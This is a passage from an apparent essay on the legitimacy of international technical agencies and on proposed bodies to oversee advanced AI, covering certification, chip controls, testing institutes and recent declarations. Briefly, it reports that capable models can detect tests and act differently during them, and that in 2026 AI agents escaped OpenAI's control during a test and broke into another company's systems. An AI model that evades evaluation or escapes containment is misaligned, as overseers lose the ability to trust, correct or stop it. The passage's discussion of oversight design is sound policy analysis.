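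Scharpf thought that bodies above the state had to rely mostly on output for their legitimacy. People accept being outvoted when they think of the majority as their own people, and he saw no such feeling across Europe as a whole. In an example he borrowed from the lawyer Joseph Weiler, if Germany absorbed Denmark and gave the Danes full representation in the German parliament, they would still not regard its decisions as their own. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) adds a category between input and output, *throughput legitimacy*, for the quality of what happens inside an institution, such as its openness and readiness to consult.

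In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy specifically for international bodies. They reject the view that a body is legitimate whenever states have agreed to it, because many states abuse their own citizens, and a government with no right to rule cannot pass that right on. They also reject the view that a global body must be democratic, a requirement none can meet because the world has no common public and no way to hold a worldwide vote.

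In their view, a legitimate body has a right to rule. People subject to its rules then have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct others, without first checking whether they like each rule. They propose three tests:

- *Minimal moral acceptability*: the body does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights such as physical security.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of changing over.
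- *Institutional integrity*: its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.

The UN's Oil-for-Food programme failed on integrity. It let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to buy food and other supplies. More than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own oversight rules.

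Buchanan and Keohane treat the tests as points in a body's favour, not strict conditions, so a body that is badly run but protects basic rights may still deserve support if the alternatives are worse. They also presume that a body is illegitimate unless democratic states keep consenting to it. Good service mainly helps an agency meet the test of comparative benefit, so Mitrany's argument covers only part of their standard. Surveys can show whether good service also wins trust in practice.

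### What people trust, and why

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2014), in *The social legitimacy of international organisations*, used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to test three explanations for people's confidence in the United Nations across many countries. People might trust the UN because it represents their interests, because they think it performs well, or because they trust political institutions in general and extend that trust to a body they know little about. Dellmuth and Tallberg found support for performance and for the extension of trust, but little for representation.

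This result favours Mitrany over those who think more democratic procedures are the way to win public support. But people's views of how well the UN solved problems were only weakly related to their confidence in it (the correlation was 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also carry over trust from other institutions, and an agency has not earned that trust. A corruption scandal in a national parliament could lower confidence in the UN even if nobody at the UN had done anything wrong.

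Surveys of this kind also leave it unclear whether approval of the UN's work leads people to trust it, since people who already like the UN may judge its work more kindly. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) addressed this problem with an experiment. In late 2016 the polling company YouGov questioned about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a sentence saying that an international organisation had one good quality, for instance that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) responds on time to financial crises. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the researchers could attribute differences in average confidence to the sentences.

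The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF. Over all three, each of the six qualities raised confidence by a statistically significant amount:

| Kind of quality | How the body works | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open meetings: +0.43 | Stronger democracy in member countries: +0.53 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: +0.46 | Problems solved effectively: +0.37 |
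| Fair | Equal say for members: +0.26 | Benefits shared equally: +0.38 |

Effective problem-solving, the quality Mitrany relied on, ranked fifth of the six qualities. When the researchers looked at each subject separately, it had a clear effect only for the IMF. Only the two democratic qualities had a clear effect for the UN's work on conflict, and none of the six did for its work on climate, though the smaller groups made real effects harder to detect. Dellmuth and colleagues think the experiment understates the effect of good work, because people would be exposed to it repeatedly in real life. That assumes people notice the work, and any confidence gained from reading one sentence may fade within a week.

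Leaders might be expected to know more than the public about an agency's work. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 people in leading positions between 2017 and 2019. The same research group also compared 599 leaders with nearly 8,900 members of the public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The leaders worked in government, party politics, business, the media, research and civil society, and the World Values Survey had interviewed the public. Both groups rated their confidence in the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Criminal Court from 0 to 3.

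Leaders averaged 1.8 and the public 1.4. The gap was widest for senior civil servants, at 0.6, and narrowest for heads of civil society groups, at 0.2. In the Philippines, the public had slightly more confidence than the leaders. The researchers chose the leaders by quota, not at random, so the averages are approximate.

The civil servants' high confidence fits the modest version of Mitrany's claim, that agencies win over the officials who deal with them. But leaders were also more confident than the public in their own national governments, by the same 0.4. The researchers paired each leader with every member of the public from the same country and found that differences in confidence in the national government correlated with differences in confidence in all six international bodies. Leaders probably trust the IMF partly because institutions in general have treated them well.

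Trust that does come from results can be lost when results worsen. Scharpf's later paper *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that during the debt crisis, average trust in the European Union fell from 57 per cent in September 2007 to 33 per cent at the end of 2012, while distrust rose from 32 to 57 per cent. Trust has since recovered to about 50 per cent. Voters who lose trust in a national government can replace it without questioning the state, but they cannot vote out the European Central Bank. Yet in 2012 governments agreed to make it a bank supervisor, so an agency can apparently gain powers without public trust if governments need it badly enough.

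*Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) finds that citizens' views of international organisations worldwide vary by country, organisation and period, but show no long-term decline. This is somewhat encouraging for the agencies, though Mitrany's theory suggests that these views should have improved.

### Why some agencies work and others only exist

Mitrany assumed that technical agencies would do their work well. In a 2017 article and in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), the political scientist Ranjit Lall examined when they do. He compared the performance of several dozen international bodies, using donor governments' evaluations and his own survey of the bodies' staff. Agencies did better when governments interfered less in their choices. Formal independence was not enough to prevent interference, because governments found ways around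 it. Agencies limited interference when their work was technically complex, and when they had partners, such as charities and other international organisations, with a stake in protecting them.

Lall's evidence complicates Mitrany's sequence, in which an agency does good work first and then gains freedom to act. If members meddle in an agency from the start, it may never do the good work that would earn it more freedom. One weakness of the evidence is that donors may score an agency highly for doing what donors like, though Lall's staff survey gives a partial check. The finding also fits the World Bank and the IAEA's laboratories reasonably well.

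Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more of the blame on the agencies' own staff. In *Rules for the World* (2004) they accept that expertise and impartial rules give an international bureaucracy real authority, but argue that staff can become so attached to the rules that they lose sight of the purpose. In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda reported hidden weapons and an informant's warning of plans to kill Tutsi, and proposed to seize the weapons. Officials in New York forbade it because peacekeepers were supposed to be neutral and act with both sides' consent. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people.

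Barnett and Finnemore chose to study failures, so they were likely to find mistakes by officials. The governments on the Security Council did not want to intervene in Rwanda either, which supports Lall's argument. But UN officials had their own reasons for caution, which more independence from governments would not have changed. Mitrany assumed technical staff simply see what a problem requires, and he had no explanation for experts who carefully apply the wrong rule.

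Other agencies fail less visibly. Julia Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations, most of them regional, and judged that only about half were functioning. About a tenth were dead, and nearly two-fifths were what she called zombies, which still had offices and held meetings but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to keep functioning if their staff had some independence and they could attract able people.

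Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer existed. Some had finished their work, like the International Refugee Organization, which resettled about a million people displaced by the Second World War and closed in 1952. Others closed when the alliance that had founded them collapsed, as the Soviet bloc's economic organisation did in 1991.

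These counts matter for anyone who judges Mitrany's theory by ICAO and the IAEA, which have both survived and stayed active. In a sample that included closed and dormant organisations, technical cooperation would grow into authority much less often. An organisation's age is not in itself a sign of trust either, because a government that has lost interest in a small organisation may find it easier to keep paying dues than to close it.

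### When the United States walked out

In *The USA, ILO, UNESCO and IAEA* (1989), the British political scientist Mark Imber tested functionalism on a different problem, US accusations that technical agencies had become politicised. The United States had made this charge against all three agencies, often over Israel, and had left each one or suspended its participation. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has had the most trouble, and the table follows its history past 1989.

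| Agency | American absence | Main objections | What happened before the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | November 1977 to February 1980 | Observer status for the Palestine Liberation Organization, and leniency towards the Soviet bloc over workers' rights | The ILO examined complaints against Soviet-bloc governments |
| IAEA | September 1982 to February 1983 | A vote rejecting the credentials of Israel's delegation | The director general confirmed Israel's full rights as a member |
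| UNESCO | End of 1984 to October 2003 | Plans for a new world order in news and information, and poor management | UNESCO reformed under a new head, and President George W. Bush later sought UN support against Iraq |
| UNESCO | End of 2018 to July 2023 | Bias against Israel, and mounting arrears | Congress made it possible to pay UNESCO again |

The length of these absences depended more on what the United States needed than on how well each agency worked. It needed IAEA inspectors to watch other countries' reactors, and nobody else could do the job, so it returned within five months. It could do without UNESCO's work on literacy and ancient monuments, and stayed away for years after UNESCO had replaced the director-general Washington disliked.

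American complaints about politics in the agencies had some substance, since a vote on Israel's credentials does nothing for reactor safety. But the Western side also used the agencies politically, as in the employers' quarrel over Soviet managers at the ILO.

UNESCO's second crisis had almost nothing to do with its performance. Two American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member, however well the agency is run. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in October 2011, by 107 votes to 14, and the agency lost more than a fifth of its regular income. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again, at the end of December 2026.

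### The World Health Organization

If success can protect an agency, it should have protected the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948. When the WHO stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing perhaps two million people a year. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the campaign, and the Soviet Union gave much of the vaccine. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. Savings on routine vaccination soon repaid the United States' contribution many times over.

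The WHO also gained authority by exercising it, much as Mitrany predicted. In 2003, during an outbreak of the lung disease SARS, its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, advised travellers to avoid several affected places without waiting for their governments' consent. Canada protested when she added Toronto. Two years later the members rewrote the International Health Regulations to let the WHO act on unofficial reports of an outbreak and declare an international emergency even if the affected country objected. In effect they approved what Brundtland had already done, but they gave the WHO no right to enter a country uninvited and no power to impose penalties.

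The Covid-19 pandemic made the limits of these powers obvious. The WHO depended on China for information, praised its response in public, and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel set up at the members' request thought it could have done so eight days earlier. In July, President Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would leave. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, and Trump issued a new one on the first day of his second term. He complained about the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its openness to political pressure, and China's much smaller payments. The departure took effect on 22 January 2026, when the United States still owed about $260 million in dues by the WHO's count.

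Eradicating smallpox did little to help the WHO in this argument. Few Americans of working age have ever seen a case, and people rarely feel grateful for avoiding a disease. An agency that works on prevention will always have this problem, because its failures are easier to see than its successes.

Trump's criticism of the WHO's performance had some basis, and the agency had also been slow to respond to Ebola in 2014. But nearly every other government went through the same pandemic and stayed, although Argentina also decided to leave. In May 2025 the members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by a fifth. They also adopted a pandemic agreement, by 124 votes to none, with a clause stating that the WHO has no authority to order lockdowns or vaccinations. They trusted the WHO with more money but not with the power to give orders. The extra dues did not make up for the loss of the largest contributor,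 the United States, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. They included the UN climate convention, which many of his supporters dislike, but also the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which have caused almost no controversy. Staying out of politics was not enough to keep the United States as a member. It stayed in ICAO and the IAEA, which it could not easily replace. Its airlines depend on ICAO's rules, and it relies on the IAEA's inspectors for information about Iran's uranium, which is one reason Iran accuses them of serving American interests.

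### Can experts govern by consent?

Even an agency that everyone trusted would face the federalists' objection that citizens never agreed to the powers it gradually gained. The American political theorist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations cannot be democratic, because citizens already struggle to control their own governments' foreign policy and would have even less control over a more distant body. He did not want to abolish such organisations, but he wanted people to count the loss of democracy as a drawback. Buchanan and Keohane add that officials in modern states already make many choices that no voter has approved, and that an international body puts more steps between voters and officials.

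Even good agreements can depart from what voters asked for, as a numerical example of Scharpf's shows. Three countries can solve a problem only by acting together. On a scale where 0 means doing nothing, voters in country A want a solution at 1, those in B at 3 and those in C at 5. Each country's loss is the distance between what it wanted and what it gets:

| Solution | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total |
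|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The solution at 3 is best overall, but A would rather do nothing, so it will refuse unless B and C compensate it. If each pays A one unit, the final losses are 0, 1 and 3, and no country does worse than it would have at 1. This is a good bargain, but voters in A and C do not get the policy they chose, and voters in B have to pay for theirs. Scharpf adds that negotiators reach such bargains by being frank with one another in private. They therefore cannot fully explain the result at home, and the opposition can always claim that they gave away too much.

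Defenders of technical agencies have three main replies. One is that a narrow mandate limits how much power voters hand over. A parliament can approve a defined task in advance without approving every later decision, as it does when it creates an independent central bank. This works as long as the task doesn't change. But Mitrany wanted tasks to grow with need, and ICAO gained its auditing power without any parliament having to ratify it.

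Defenders also point to states' freedom to stay out or leave. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of a fair association of democratic states. Countries have very unequal stakes in subjects such as trade, and equal votes in a world parliament would not reflect this. Lefkowitz thinks the real advantage of an association is that each state may decide whether to enter an agreement.

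But only some countries can leave an agency without serious harm. Buchanan and Keohane note that a weak democracy would suffer badly outside the WTO, so its consent is hardly voluntary. The United States can leave the WHO and fund its own disease laboratories, but Thailand would lose its tourists if it left ICAO. The right to leave therefore gives an agency more reason to listen to its largest members than to the rest. It can also defeat an agency's purpose. A country that quits the postal union mostly disrupts its own mail, but North Korea, the country inspectors most needed to watch, escaped inspection by leaving the nuclear treaty.

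The remaining reply is regular review, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that governments might have to reaffirm an agency's founding treaty from time to time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came close to this, since it required a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more secure, but the countries without nuclear weapons gave up one of their few means of pressing the five members that had them to disarm.

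Buchanan and Keohane also want journalists, campaigners and other outsiders to have enough information to challenge an agency's goals as well as its results. Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as a sign of illegitimacy, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether an agency has broken its own rules but can easily see that it refuses to answer questions. ICAO does fairly well by this measure, since it publishes its audit scores. The IAEA has a harder choice, because governments would be less willing to open their plants if it published everything its inspectors saw.

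Outsiders also have to understand the information they are given. Complex technical work helped the agencies in Lall's study keep governments from meddling, but such work also makes agencies harder for citizens to check. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds a similar problem in six existing arrangements, most of them for overseeing AI, which he graded on qualities drawn from political theory. Disclosure would fix most of the problems with secret software that helps judges sentence offenders, since any statistician could assess it. It helps much less with the most capable AI models, some of which can detect a test and behave differently during it. In his cases, legitimacy came under strain more consistently than the power to correct or stop a system. The most capable models were also under the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether the models or the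 institutions caused the strain. He also gave all the grades himself.

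## What would a narrowly scoped AI agency do?

An agency to oversee advanced AI could check governments, companies, computer chips or scientific evidence, and people who call for one do not always say which. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) recalls that several academics, companies and governments, as well as the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, but that nobody offered a substantive plan.

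*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies: a commission to establish what experts agree on, an organisation to set and monitor standards, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and identifies seven models, including ones for emergency response and benefit sharing. Both papers catalogue the options and leave most of the working details to others.

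Four designs are now detailed enough to compare.

| Design | What it would inspect | Whom it would bind | What follows a breach | Scope and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | National AI regulators | Member governments, and in practice anyone who trades with them | Members refuse the state's AI products and may stop selling it chips | All civilian AI; medium depth |
| IAEA for AI with a chip agreement | Developers, large data centres and advanced chips | Governments that want advanced chips, and their companies | Members stop selling the state large numbers of advanced chips | Only the largest models; fairly deep |
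| Scientific panels and testing institutes | Published evidence, and models that companies choose to share | Nobody | Nothing | Broad (panels) or narrow (institutes); shallow |
| Enforcement of a ban on superintelligence | Chips, training runs and some research | Every state, including non-members | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Narrow; very deep |

### Certifying states

The first design comes from Trager and colleagues, whose *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify states. Each state would still license its own developers, and the organization would judge how well the state supervised them. The scheme would not cover armed forces. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, explains that national rules alone are not enough because AI can do harm across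 borders and its supply chains run through many countries.

The plan borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. The International Maritime Organization is a UN agency that writes safety rules for ships. Port inspectors can detain a ship that breaks them, whatever flag it flies. The leading industrial countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members and is not based on a treaty. Its assessors examine countries' laws and how well those laws are enforced. It publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as riskier. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and rewrote much of its financial crime law to get off it.

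Suppose a country of thirty million people has one company that trains large AI models and sells them abroad. The organisation's members adopt a standard under which every government must license such companies, see independent test results before a model goes on sale, and have the power to stop a company that ignores the rules. The country passes a law and opens an AI safety office with forty staff.

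If the organisation worked like ICAO, its auditors would then examine the office, not the company's models. They find in the licensing files that the office approved the company's newest model based on a summary the company wrote, and that nobody on the office's staff could have repeated the tests. The country gets a year to fix this. It hires six engineers, but the ministry will not suspend the company's licence because the company is a large employer, so the organisation withdraws the country's certificate.

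The other members apply their own import laws, which forbid goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. The company's foreign customers cancel their contracts. A carmaker in the same country can no longer export its cars, because their driver-assistance software uses the company's model. Members may also stop selling the country the specialised chips the company needs for its next model. The carmaker and its unions, who had never thought about AI regulation, start calling the ministry. The ministry suspends the company's licence until outside testers have checked the model. The auditors then return, and the country gets its certificate back.

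Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to enforce these import and export rules to keep its own certificate. A member that quietly kept trading with the uncertified country would then risk losing its certificate and facing the same restrictions.

The audits are functionalist in Mitrany's sense, since they would serve regulators who need to know whether they can rely on one another. The trade ban is a bargain between governments. When ICAO began auditing, governments could already turn away substandard foreign aircraft. With AI, they would have to agree to give up some trade with one another before a failed audit could have consequences, and that agreement would amount to a trade treaty. The United States already bars cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity software, starting with the 2027 model year, but it decided this alone and for reasons of national security.

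### Inspecting developers and controlling chips

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, uses *compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Developers train a model by running calculations on thousands of chips for months, and the total is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Belfield sets the threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵. Belfield wants his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a handful of developers.

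Each government would first regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and check that governments and companies followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology it oversees, for instance by helping poorer countries with skills and computing power. Roehrlich argues that combining oversight with promotion made the IAEA's inspections acceptable.

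The inspections would become more intrusive in stages. Staff would begin by comparing what companies had promised with what they had published. Later the agency would monitor large data centres remotely. In one proposal, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to random chips, and a chip busy with a secret training run fails to answer in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Finally, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and open randomly chosen racks to check the monitoring equipment for tampering.

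Inspectors can detect tampering by checking a small random sample of racks, even in an enormous data centre. If a company had tampered with one rack in twenty, the chance that sixty randomly chosen racks would all be sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors would catch the company about nineteen times out of twenty.

Belfield relies on a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, for penalties. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New chips also make old ones uncompetitive so quickly that a country could not rely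 on a stockpile for long.

Members would give every advanced chip a number and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt sends a signal to a chip that should be in Paris, some 450 kilometres away, the reply can arrive in about 5 milliseconds. A reply from a chip smuggled to Shanghai, nearly 9,000 kilometres away, would take almost 90. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip in China at a few microseconds, which is far too low. The longer true delay makes the check easier.) Smugglers cannot speed up a chip's reply, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one.

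Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to existing export controls, and fears of espionage. Large chip buyers without strong AI laws, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might complain that the agreement unfairly allows only some states to have a dangerous technology, as many countries complain about the NPT. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip exports, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in. This reply depends on the restrictions remaining strong, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

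Belfield's agency would monitor companies and their facilities, while Trager's would monitor governments, but Belfield regards these as points on a spectrum. He also expects his agency to grow in a way that Haas would have recognised, because existing rules will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". That is plausible for the agency, which could start with shared test methods and add tasks as regulators found they needed them. The chip agreement, however, depends on the producing countries deciding to refuse customers, and routine cooperation cannot replace that decision. Like the NPT, it is a bargain in which governments accept inspection in return for access.

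### Bodies that advise and test

Many governments would rather start with bodies that have no powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss its findings. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that its 40 members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

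The panel's experts may read, assess and publish, but they cannot demand a company's test results, and governments may ignore their reports. They have still spoken plainly about particular events. In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from OpenAI's control and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The panel also covers much more than loss of control. Another of its papers stressed the value of testing models in local languages, and one member, Vukosi Marivate, pointed out that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte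 der Menschheit* reported.

Guterres says that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. This gives the UN process some input legitimacy, in Scharpf's sense, which meetings of a dozen rich countries lack. China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the same month with 29 signatories.

National testing institutes are narrower. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain founded the first in 2023, and the following year about ten governments linked theirs in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes also compare their methods. Salter, who influenced Mitrany, wanted international administration to work in much the same way.

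AI safety institutes depend on companies and governments for access to the models. The Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving Britain's institute early access for safety tests, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Britain had no treaty to invoke, and its institute could not test those models before release while the block lasted.

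### Enforcing a ban

Some researchers think testing and licensing would come too late for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, stop advancing dangerous AI capabilities until they can do so safely. People would keep using today's safe applications.

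Under the proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The two limits fit together. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them, running without a pause, would need this long to reach the training limit:

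10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Anyone with too few chips to attract inspectors would therefore take a very long time to break the main rule. A training run above the limit would be illegal whatever its purpose, just as an unlicensed uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But a better training method could produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research into such methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor people as well as machines, and the IAEA does much less monitoring of people.

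If a state broke the rules, the others could begin with sanctions. In an extreme case they could sabotage or destroy its data centres, and they could do the same to a state that had never joined. The design is as narrow as anything Mitrany proposed, but it has nothing else in common with his agencies. It resembles the Atomic Development Authority and the minimalist federalists' world government, because a founding treaty would have to grant all its powers at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

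### The September call and the October letter

Governments have so far agreed on much less than any of these plans would need. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre, the leaders of Finland and Norway, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The text that Stubb's office published lists 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

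The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification is the most demanding of these three functions, since it means putting inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres. The leaders did not specify what states should do once they had met, and the ability to meet quickly was not enough for the League's Council.

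About 400 scientists, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more limited request on 13 October. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the exact figure as 463 signatories from 34 countries. They were responding to the escape of OpenAI's agents and to similar incidents at other companies. For now, they want developers to *air-gap* any model that can carry out cyberattacks, isolating it from outside networks. They also want an international body to work out safe ways of giving such models more access. Developers would have to report every serious containment failure to this body, which would keep a register and eventually make it public.

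Mitrany would probably have started here. The agency would have one technical job, which developers themselves need done because each can learn from the others' failures, as airlines learn from accident reports. It could take on more if the work required it. Compulsory reporting would still need national laws, and the scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate. LeCun did not sign, and he has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, which seems a good reason to keep a register of them. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

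### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The copy that the Government of the Netherlands published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the company Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

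The signatories made these promises:

- Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks, and will build ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and recognise a need to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.
- All of them will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents.

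The shutdown promise is the most specific, and the section on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now admits no outside evaluators could keep this promise without admitting any. The signatories promise "strict compliance" only with the standards of national authorities, which companies mostly have to obey already. On incidents, they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The word "verification" also seems to have been a late addition. It is among the urgent priorities in the French presidency's text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch text, but not in the Canadian one.

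The Paris Call contains no penalties and creates no body to check compliance. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable in the French announcement either, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told the press that the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed a separate accord at the White House in September, but that is voluntary too. National governments can do far more. In June the US government, worried about a reported way around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days.

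Most of the Paris Call is functionalist. Shared test methods, a public store of results, and early warnings would help every signatory, and no government gave up an important power. If the signatories build these and come to rely on them, they will have the beginnings of an agency, even if they don't call it one.

### Selling on conditions

Macron told a summit in Barbados on 23 November that 18 national leaders and 11 heads of AI companies had signed the Paris Call, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the European Union adopted that condition, the Call would become a bargain much like Trager's, in which companies or countries sign or lose customers. But it would have no auditors, so a company could meet the condition just by signing.

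Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government's contracts for AI systems to include the right to switch them off. She also thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Barbados is a tiny market, so a seller could refuse to sell to a government that demands the switch-off right, unless many small countries wrote the same term into their contracts.

Guterres, who hosted the summit with Mottley, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He wanted compatible national systems rather than one set of rules for the world. The summit's text is a nonbinding political appeal, and it names no donors for his proposed $3 billion fund to help poorer countries build AI skills and capacity. He leaves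 office at the end of December, so the deadline will come under his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of successor as critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

Two days after the summit, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, but it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In March 2024 the Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI without a vote, with more than 120 countries as sponsors. Governments will meet informally at the UN on 15 December to discuss responsible AI, and will hold the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

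## Could an AI agency gain authority as earlier agencies did?

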